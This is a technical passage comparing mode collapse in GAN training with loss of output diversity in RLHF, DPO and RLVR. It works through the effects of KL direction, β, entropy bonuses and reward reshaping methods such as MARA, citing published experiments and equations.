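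Both orders have the same optimal value, −log 4, but only the original order singles out the data distribution. In the swapped order, the discriminator can reach that value by outputting 0.5 for every input, and all generators then score the same, whether or not they have collapsed.

Gradient training follows neither order exactly, because it alternates small steps between the generator and the discriminator. Each generator step treats the current discriminator as fixed, so Metz and colleagues describe it as a partial collapse towards the point the discriminator rates highest. The discriminator then lowers its rating there, another cluster becomes the highest rated, and the generator moves towards that one. In Goodfellow's words, practitioners hope that the procedure "will behave like min max but it often behaves like max min".

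### Unrolling the discriminator

The remedy of Metz and colleagues makes each generator step allow for the discriminator's response. Before updating the generator, the algorithm simulates K updates of the discriminator's weights θ_D. It then computes the generator's loss with the simulated weights θ_D^K:

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = V(θ_G, θ_D^K)

The simulated weights depend on the generator's weights θ_G, because the discriminator trains on the generator's samples. The gradient therefore has two parts:

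df_K/dθ_G = ∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_D^K) · (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

An ordinary GAN uses only the direct part, ∂V/∂θ_G. The product after it, the reaction part, measures how the discriminator would shift if the generator changed and how that shift would affect the loss. Suppose the generator moves more of its samples into one cluster. The simulated discriminator lowers its rating of that cluster, the loss rises, and the gradient opposes the move.

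Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014 running more real discriminator updates between generator updates. This improves the discriminator but still leaves out the reaction part. The omission would be harmless if the discriminator were fully trained, because V no longer changes with θ_D at its maximum and the reaction part is therefore zero. But Goodfellow estimated that full training takes tens of thousands of steps for each generator update.

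With ten simulated steps, the generator on the ring soon covered all eight clusters and converged to the data distribution. Metz and colleagues then built a harder dataset by stacking three handwritten digits in each image. They counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the generator produced.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
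| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than unrolling did, and even the best setting missed 183 combinations. (The dip at one unrolling step is within the experiment's error.) But within each row, the networks, the data and the target distribution were the same. Only the generator's gradient differed, and improving it recovered modes, so their absence was a failure of training.

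### When the optimum itself is narrow

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, examined what happens in RLHF and DPO when people disagree. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and a fraction p of people prefer A. In terms of the preference odds, p/(1 − p), the odds formula is

π⋆(A) / π⋆(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

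If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and 60 per cent of people prefer A, the optimum gives A a probability of 60 per cent at β = 1 and about 98 per cent at β = 0.1. The table shows this probability for three levels of agreement.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

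Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so the right-hand columns are the realistic ones. They also extend the result to more than two answers, replacing p with the share of people who like an answer best. One example uses a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with an imagined split of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would pick the most popular answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser.

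They apply the same reasoning to style, arguing that even if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal policy will nearly always use the same one. The top row of the table shows that this depends heavily on β. A 52 to 48 preference becomes a near certainty when β is 0.01, but only a 69 per cent probability when β is 0.1.

Whether 98 per cent is too much depends on why the other 40 per cent of people chose differently. If they made mistakes, the sharpening removes noise, as a majority vote would, but if they held a different view, it removes that view. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same scores in both cases. Slocum and colleagues concede that much of the disagreement in their training data, where raters differed on 37 per cent of comparisons, is probably noise.

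Their proposed fix, soft preference learning, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. Written out, it is

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

where the entropy H(π) rewards variety, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) penalises responses that are improbable under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α. At the new optimum, the odds of A to B are the reference odds to the power β/α times the preference odds to the power 1/α. Setting α = β restores ordinary RLHF, and α = 1 leaves the preference odds as they are, whatever the value of β.

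### Every response keeps some probability

A standard argument is that a KL penalty rules out collapse altogether. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) state it as a corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a generator to write faulty reasoning steps and a reward model to catch them, with a KL penalty on both. For a fixed payoff, the generator's optimum is the reference probability times an exponential. An exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

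The mathematics is right, but it concerns only the support of the distribution, the set of responses with a probability above zero. A response can be in the support and still be so unlikely that no one ever sees it. With equal reference probabilities, β = 0.1 and an 80 to 20 preference, answer B keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user would need roughly 730,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. With a 60 to 40 preference and β = 0.01, B's probability is about one in 400 quadrillion.

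Models trained with and without the penalty both have full support, because a language model computes the probabilities of its next token with a softmax, which gives every token a positive value. Even a model that writes the same poem for every request therefore has full support. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as β, the weight of the penalty, goes to zero. The useful quantity is the size of the odds, which the KL penalty keeps moderate only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

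### A lopsided reference model

A large β brings a different problem, in which the tuned model virtually disregards some people's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and trace it to the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces A 99 times as often as B, while 60 per cent of people prefer B. At β = 1 the optimal odds of A to B are 99 × (40/60), or 66 to 1, so A still appears 98.5 per cent of the time.

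Lowering β weakens the influence of the reference model but sharpens the preferences. In this example, A's share falls to 63 per cent at β = 0.1 and to 3 per cent at β = 0.05. A β of about 0.081 would give 40 per cent. Other pairs of answers would need other values, so no single β makes a model match people's preferences for every pair.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from the reference models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. For many prompts, one response was overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly because the responses differ in length. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less probable. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because a mode is a kind of answer rather than a particular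 string. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and a long answer has many.

Xiao and colleagues then asked which bonus R(π) would make the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). Maximising the sum of π(y) · (r(y) + R(π(y))) over all distributions requires

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant

For the policy to match, r must equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this shows that the derivative of π · R(π) has to be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

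R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect the optimum. The remaining term is −log π, whose average is the entropy. The matching objective is therefore reward plus entropy with a weight of 1, and it does not include the reference model. In the notation of Slocum and colleagues, α = 1 and there is no cross-entropy term.

In practice this objective produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. (Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so fluent text scores low.) This happened because nearly all possible strings are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and a single sensible answer would need a reward about 108 points higher than the meaningless ones to be as probable as all of them together. Although the reference model biases the result,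 it also keeps the output in English.

Xiao and colleagues' final version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so the match improved but was still far from exact.

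The extra entropy may not have added much variety. At β = 0.1, responses from the matched OPT models had an entropy of 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 1.85 after standard RLHF. These values make sense only as averages per token. The matched responses were more than twice as long, at 229 to 257 tokens instead of 110, so their total entropy was much higher. The bonus applies to the whole response, so a model can evidently increase its bonus by writing more.

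### Training on expected reward alone

Some training recipes, particularly in RLVR, drop the KL penalty. The optimum is then any distribution over the top-scoring responses, and how training gets there becomes important. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, and a_i is its reward minus the policy's current average reward, then

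d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Each outcome's update is scaled by that outcome's probability, because the policy gets feedback on an outcome only as often as it samples it. Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting log-odds as growing linearly with time, which would mean that the odds grow exponentially.

The equation implies slower growth. With two outcomes and a reward gap of Δ, the right-hand side is 2 · p_i · p_j · Δ, which shrinks as one outcome's probability approaches 1. Starting from even odds, the log-odds L satisfy L + sinh L = Δt. After a while the odds, rather than their logarithm, grow in proportion to time. Raising the better outcome's probability from 98.3 to 99.9 per cent takes about 14 times as long as it took to reach 98.3 per cent. The policy still approaches complete collapse, because there is no equilibrium before that point. The log-odds grow strictly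 linearly under natural-gradient methods, which cancel the factor p_i.

The factor also affects outcomes with equal rewards. Suppose a problem has two correct answers with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0, and the policy starts with 50 and 25 per cent on the correct answers and 25 per cent on the wrong one. Any split between the correct answers is optimal. Solving the equation shows that by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.3 per cent, the correct ones stand at 91 and 9 per cent. A natural-gradient method would have kept their ratio at two to one, so this loss of variety comes entirely from the way the policy is trained.

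Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective and gives training a finite optimum, the distribution π⋆. Under π⋆, equally rewarded answers have the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. Sinha and colleagues' result therefore describes the limit in which β is zero, while Slocum and colleagues' result covers positive values.

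To remove the factor, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The policy then stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They added this to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. They estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. They tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems with several valid solutions that a program could check, and measured what share of the valid solutions appeared in repeated sampling.

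| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These experiments use RLVR, and applying the method to preferences raises two problems. First, Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Rewards of 1 and 2 would give shares of 33 and 67 per cent. Adding 10 to both rewards changes no predicted preference, but the shares would become 48 and 52 per cent. Second, the method needs outcomes that repeat. If all 16 poems in a group differ in wording, each has a frequency of one sixteenth, and the scaling treats them all alike even if they share one idea.

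### Narrow optimum or imperfect training

Nobody can compute a real run's optimum over all possible responses, so we can't tell exactly how much of its lost variety comes from each of these two causes. Experiments can still show that each cause reduces variety.

The best evidence that the objective matters comes from Slocum and colleagues. They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct several times on the same preference data, keeping β at 0.1 and varying only the entropy weight α, from its standard value to eleven times that. As α rose, responses to the same prompt became less alike in meaning and disagreed with one another more. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, standard DPO made a model's probabilities less reliable as estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct, as one would expect if the optimum exaggerates small preferences. A slightly higher α made them more reliable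 than before tuning, without reducing accuracy.

This does not prove that the runs reached their optimum, because a run that stopped early would also produce more varied outputs with a larger α. Doubling α halves the change in log-odds that the policy needs to fit the same preference.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that some runs stop well short of the optimum. They applied standard RLHF to OPT-1.3B at β = 1 and at β = 0.1. At the optimum, lowering β this much turns a 60 to 40 preference into 98 to 2, but the entropy per token barely moved, from 1.84 to 1.85, and the distance from the reference model rose only from 0.00 to 0.02. The small distance is weaker evidence than it seems, because if it is also an average per token, it adds up to about 2.2 over a response of 110 tokens, which is enough to reduce nine equally likely answers to one. The near-identical entropies are harder to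 reconcile with both runs having reached their optimum. Developers may even stop short on purpose, as Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy that OpenAI appears to have used.

Training can also narrow a policy more than its objective requires. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which a policy moves step by step to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to endpoint A and 7 to endpoint B. They trained the policy by GRPO with an entropy bonus. It reached both endpoints early in training but ended up going to A nearly 100 per cent of the time. If the bonus counts the entropy of whole paths, the optimum gives all 42 paths the same probability, so A gets 83 per cent. The policy lost an endpoint that the optimum includes, much as a GAN does, although here there was only one learner and the reward was fixed.

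So imperfect training can leave a tuned model either more or less varied than its optimum. Some of the variety missing from a finished chat model is lost before training uses any rewards or preference pairs, so neither effect explains it. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues followed, much of the variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning.

### What a frozen reward model changes

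Part of the GAN explanation does apply to preference fine-tuning. Barnett's proposition concerns a generator trained against a fixed discriminator, and a policy trained against a frozen reward model is in the same position. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, even a 51 to 49 preference would lead such a policy to always give the majority's answer.

In a GAN, however, concentrating on the outputs that currently score highest is a mistake, because the objective accounts for how the discriminator will change in response and the generator's gradient does not. In standard RLHF the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so there is no min-max order to reverse by mistake. The objective itself favors concentrating on high-scoring outputs, up to the limit set by the KL penalty.

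Unrolling fails to transfer for the same reason. It works through the factor dθ_D/dθ_G, the change in the discriminator's weights when the generator changes. With a frozen reward model that factor is zero, so the unrolled gradient equals the ordinary one however many steps the algorithm simulates. Recovering the lost modes then requires either changing the target, through β, the entropy weight, the reference model or the preference data, or making the reward fall as an output becomes common.

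## Choosing the divergence and the loss function

GANs still lost modes when researchers replaced divergences that tolerate missing modes, such as reverse KL, with ones that punish them heavily, such as forward KL. This kind of replacement has a larger effect in preference fine-tuning because it changes the optimum. A GAN's divergence compares the generator with the data and reaches zero only when the two match, so the optimum is the same for every choice. The penalty in preference fine-tuning compares the policy with the reference model, and the optimum is a compromise between a high reward and a small penalty, so it depends on which penalty is used.

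### Swapping divergences in GANs

GANs became known for sharp images when variational autoencoders, another kind of generative model, produced blurry ones. Many researchers, including Goodfellow, attributed the blur to forward KL and the sharpness to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which behaves somewhat more like reverse KL. On this view, the choice of divergence explained both the sharp images and the missing modes.

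Testing the idea takes a GAN that minimises something else. The divergences in question all belong to one family, the f-divergences:

D_f(p ‖ q) = E_q[f(p(x)/q(x))]

Here p is the model, q is the distribution it is compared with, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. Every f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a GAN's discriminator D estimates that ratio. At its optimum, D(x)/(1 − D(x)) equals p_data(x)/p_gen(x). *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) replaces the two logarithms in the GAN value function with functions derived from f, so that the generator minimises the chosen f-divergence when the discriminator is optimal.

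For forward KL alone, Goodfellow had already found a shorter route. The generator maximises the average of D/(1 − D) over its own samples. If the discriminator is optimal and stays fixed during the step, the gradient is

Σ ∇p_gen(x) · p_data(x)/p_gen(x) = Σ p_data(x) · ∇log p_gen(x)

with both sums over all x. The right-hand side is the gradient of the data's log-likelihood, so following it reduces forward KL. In the earlier example of a generator that draws a 1 nine times out of ten, each 7 now earns it 5 and each 1 earns it 0.56.

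GANs trained to minimise forward KL still produced sharp samples and covered few modes. Goodfellow also observed that reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model has room for. If the data have ten equally common modes, a model that covers five has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, while a model that covers one has a reverse KL of log 10, or 2.30. A model with room for five modes should therefore cover all five, but GANs often covered fewer than they had room for. He concluded that the low coverage came from a defect in the training procedure, which the max-min account describes, rather than from the divergence.

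The forward-KL experiment is weaker evidence than it may look, because the loss corresponds to forward KL only when the discriminator is optimal. With a real discriminator, the generator may never have minimised forward KL. Goodfellow also pointed out that nearly all of the gradient in his version comes from the few samples that the discriminator rates most realistic, which makes the gradient very noisy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that choosing a divergence in theory gives little control over the modes a GAN ends up with, but it doesn't show what a GAN would do if it truly minimised forward KL.

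### Learning where the divergence gives no gradient

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested whether GAN training works by reducing its divergence. If the data lie on one line and the generator's samples lie on a parallel line, the two distributions have no point in common, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart the lines are. Moving the generator's line slightly closer doesn't change the divergence, so gradient descent on it would never move the generator.

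They tested this case, which earlier critics of GANs had posed as a thought experiment. The data lay on a random line in a high-dimensional space. The generator mapped a single random number to a point on another line, whose position and direction it had to learn. With the non-saturating loss, the generator's line moved onto the data over 200,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates for each. With the same learning rate, the fit was worse in higher dimensions, but the method worked where descent on the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have failed.

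This happens because the discriminator learns from samples rather than from the two densities, so its output can still slope from one line towards the other. That slope may be tiny where the discriminator is confident, but the non-saturating loss magnifies it. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the divergence describes where training should end but gives little information about how it gets there.

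Fedus and colleagues also examined the gradient penalty, a term added to the discriminator's loss to keep the length of the discriminator's gradient close to 1. The penalty was originally derived from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It also improved the non-saturating GAN in their experiments, although that GAN does not minimise the Wasserstein distance. A new loss can therefore work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

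*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared competing GAN losses using the same network architecture and tuning budget. With enough tuning and restarts, most losses reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than the non-saturating loss from 2014. Part of the progress that earlier papers credited to new losses must therefore have come from more careful tuning.

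### Other divergences in DPO

Wang and colleagues brought the f-divergences to preference fine-tuning in 2023. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the reverse KL penalty with β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref). Write u(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of a response. For a pair in which people preferred a to b, the loss is

L = −log σ( β f′(u(a)) − β f′(u(b)) )

where f′ is the derivative of f.

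| Divergence | f′(u) |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| α-divergence, with α between 0 and 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α |
| Forward KL | −1/u |

With reverse KL, the two 1s cancel, which leaves ordinary DPO. The α-divergence interpolates between reverse KL, as α approaches 0, and forward KL, as α approaches 1.

The loss is valid only for some choices of f. Maximising reward minus penalty, under the constraints that probabilities sum to one and are never negative, gives

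r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ − μ(y)

The constant λ enforces the first constraint. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The term μ(y) enforces the second. It is zero for any response with a positive probability, but for a response with zero probability it can take a positive value that the policy does not determine. Recovering the reward therefore requires an optimal policy that gives every response a positive probability. Wang and colleagues proved that this holds if the reference model does too, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at u = 0. All four divergences in the table meet these conditions on f′, but the chi-squared divergence fails the last one because its derivative, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), is −2 at u = 0. A bad enough response therefore gets zero probability, and its reward cannot be recovered from the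 policy.

The same preference changes the model less under a mass-covering penalty such as forward KL. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, people prefer the first by 3 to 2, and β is 0.1. The optimal model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time under reverse KL and 89 per cent under forward KL. Both are far above the 60 per cent of people who prefer that answer, but the less popular answer is about six times as common under forward KL.

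Wang and colleagues' main experiment tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on a public dataset of human preferences between chat responses. They drew 25 responses to each test prompt and computed several measures of variety, including entropy and self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses overlap in wording. A lower self-BLEU means more variety. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 1:

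| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Variety rises down the table as accuracy falls, so forward KL trades accuracy for variety. The loss of accuracy is also more serious than the percentages make it look. All the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs, which would give a standard error of about three percentage points. In that case, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by only one pair, and forward KL got 139 pairs right where guessing would get about 128. The model trained with forward KL may therefore have learned almost nothing about what people prefer, and a model that has barely moved from its starting point would keep most of its variety.

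The comparison also doesn't show that forward KL is the best way to increase variety. The same β restrains a policy to different degrees under different divergences, as the 98 and 89 per cent above illustrate. Raising β under reverse KL would also increase variety and lose some accuracy, so a fair test would plot accuracy against variety for each divergence over many values of β. Wang and colleagues did plot reward against entropy in a smaller experiment, in which GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews. Entropy was again lowest under reverse KL and highest under forward KL. In a third experiment they measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It grew during training, but less with a larger β.

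f-DPO remains a useful piece of mathematics, but its experiments used small models by current standards. Wang and colleagues had little success with the same penalties inside PPO's reward, where training became unstable.

### A forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

The phrase "using forward KL" can refer to two different procedures. One is to choose a target distribution and minimise KL(target ‖ model), as supervised training does. The other is to maximise reward with a penalty of β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the second procedure does not inherit the properties of the first. (An earlier version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, contains the derivations and experiments that follow.)

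With reverse KL the distinction hardly matters, since maximising the penalised reward is itself a reverse-KL fit to π⋆. With forward KL this equivalence breaks down. To see why, suppose that some fixed target h existed such that maximising the penalised reward was the same as minimising KL(h ‖ π). The two objectives would then have proportional derivatives with respect to each π(y). Working this out gives

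h(y) = (c + a · r(y)) · π(y) + a · β · π_ref(y)

where a and c are constants. The supposed target contains the policy itself, so it moves whenever the policy moves. Only a reward that is the same for every response avoids this. The reason is that the reward term is an average over the policy's own samples. A real forward-KL fit would average over samples from the target, including kinds of response that the policy has stopped producing.

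The forward-KL penalty still has an optimum, provided that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-scoring responses:

π_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number slightly larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers with equal reference probability and rewards of 1 and 0, and let β be 0.1. Then Λ must satisfy

0.05/(Λ − 1) + 0.05/Λ = 1

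which gives Λ = 1.0525. The better answer gets 0.05/0.0525, or about 95 per cent. Under reverse KL its odds are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1.

| β | Better answer, reverse KL | Better answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 99.5% |

Both columns approach 100 per cent as β shrinks, so a forward-KL penalty does not prevent concentration. But the worse response's probability falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. With equal reference probabilities, reverse KL makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as the worse one. Under the forward-KL formula, it is about 200 times as likely. In a thousand samples, the worse response would appear several times under forward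 KL and never under reverse KL.

Whether that is an advantage depends on the response. In RLVR, a reward of 0 usually means a wrong answer, which is not worth preserving. The variety that matters is among answers with equally high rewards, and forward KL preserves it no better than reverse KL does. Two responses with the same reward have the same denominator in the formula for π_fwd, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as under the reference model, as they also do with reverse KL.

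Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer 45 per cent, a rare correct answer 5 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1. These are the optimal probabilities:

| Answer | Reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 45% | 90% | 86% |
| Rare, correct | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Wrong | 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% |

With either divergence, the common answer stays nine times as likely as the rare one. Switching to forward KL only brings back some wrong answers, and lowering β would not help the rare answer either.

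### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues looked for a better target and found it in the odds formula. Under reverse KL, two responses are equally likely at the optimum when

r(b) − r(a) = β · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))

so a response that is rarer under the reference model needs a reward that is higher by exactly this amount. They checked the condition in a simulation with two good modes. The more common mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. The condition predicts that the policy's preference will switch from one to the other at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. It did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

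Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts rewards so that the condition holds for all good responses at once. It first sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch it then picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Each good response y gets the new reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and all other rewards stay the same. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good response ends up with the same probability. In the example above, the rare correct answer would get a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, and both correct answers would end up at 50 per cent. With a reverse-KL penalty, this amounts to using the anchor's reference probability in place of the response's own, so that good but unusual responses no longer pay for being unusual.

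In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was asked for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Without MARA, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training. In many runs with MARA, the model gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

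The ordinary runs collapsed more severely than the theory of the optimum predicts. At the optimum, the odds of 1 against 2 should have stayed at the reference model's odds, but they went to an extreme. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for GRPO and related methods. All correct answers in a group receive the same credit, so the one that the policy happens to sample more often is reinforced more, and the imbalance grows with each update. Sinha and colleagues traced a similar effect to the outcome's own probability in the gradient. Like MARA, their inverse probability scaling changes the reward and leaves the divergence alone, but it favours outcomes that are rare under the current policy, whereas MARA favours responses that are rare under the reference model. They argue that with this scaling, a KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets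 how close the policy stays to the reference.

The second test is closer to RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a learned reward model, and scored the results with a different reward model. They also counted how many distinct kinds of answer the model gave to creative prompts.

| Method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
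|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores, 0.25 for the counts and 0.01 for semantic diversity. MARA with a forward-KL penalty beat RLOO, the algorithm it modifies, by about two standard errors on the number of distinct answers. With reverse KL, the gain is small enough to be noise. Semantic diversity stayed below the starting model's level under every method, so the effect here is much smaller than with the random numbers.

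One reason may be that MARA evens out probability across individual strings, not across kinds of answer. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, giving every wording equal probability makes the first idea a hundred times as likely as the second. The third test, on a model that proposes drug molecules, fits this explanation. On one task MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on average, against 6,569 for the standard algorithm. But its count of structurally distinct groups was no higher, at 59 against 67, and in the other three comparisons the two counts differed by at most one.

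### Mass-covering losses in reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Several RLVR studies report gains from mass-covering divergences. These results seem to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but less so once we account for how each method uses the divergence.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first have the original model attempt every training problem eight times. They put the problems it nearly always solves in one set and the rest in another. They train the model on the harder set with reward alone, and on the easier set with only a divergence from the original model, computed on stored correct answers. When the divergence is forward KL, the loss on a stored answer y is −log π(y) plus a constant, which is ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct answers. This loss doesn't compete with reward on the same problem, as a penalty added to the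 reward would.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries and tested it on Bird, a set of similar problems, on Spider, a different set of SQL problems, and on mathematics. "Pass@16" is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The mathematics column averages several such measures, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
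|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally on Bird. Forward KL does better on Spider and in mathematics, which test whether the model has kept skills it had before. Pass@16 also measures how many problems the model can solve, not how many different solutions it finds for each. Li, Zhou and colleagues did observe several styles of solution under forward KL and only one under reverse KL, but most of their evidence concerns forgetting.

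The effect of the divergence's direction is also hard to separate from the effect of the rehearsal that comes with it. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so using it means rehearsing those answers throughout training. A variant with the Jensen-Shannon divergence rehearsed only the 692 problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight, about 8 per cent of the data. Even so, pass@16 rose to 73.5 per cent on Bird and 87.2 per cent on Spider. When the same variant applied both the reward and the divergence to all the problems, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6 per cent, higher than before training, but the trade-off from f-DPO returned, with accuracy on a single attempt falling to 57.4 per cent, below GRPO.

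*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which samples a group of responses to a prompt and builds a target distribution over that group alone, with each response's share proportional to exp(reward/α). DMPO then compares this target with how the policy weights the same responses and adds the mismatch to the GRPO loss. Restricting the target to a group avoids the intractable sum over all possible responses, but it also prevents the method from recovering a kind of answer that the policy no longer samples.

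DMPO is motivated as an approximation of forward KL, but its loss is the squared difference between the target distribution and the policy's. The gradient of forward KL contains the target probability divided by the policy's, which can become enormous when the policy gives a response almost no probability. The squared difference avoids this problem, but it is symmetric in the two distributions. Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the distributions are close, so an approximation that is accurate only in that case cannot favour one over the other. DMPO's results are therefore weak evidence about forward KL in particular.

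*Beyond Mode Collapse* also includes a proposition that a perfect match to DMPO's target makes the policy sample each response in proportion to exp(reward/α). This does not hold for whole responses, because DMPO measures the policy's preferences by the average log-probability per token. Suppose two responses of 400 tokens have rewards that differ by 0.1, with α = 1. A perfect match requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.1 per token, which adds up to 40 over the response and makes the better one about 10^17 times as likely. Sampling in proportion to exp(reward) would make it only 1.1 times as likely. A perfect match does require equal probability for responses with equal rewards and equal lengths. In that respect DMPO resembles MARA and does something that neither KL penalty can do.

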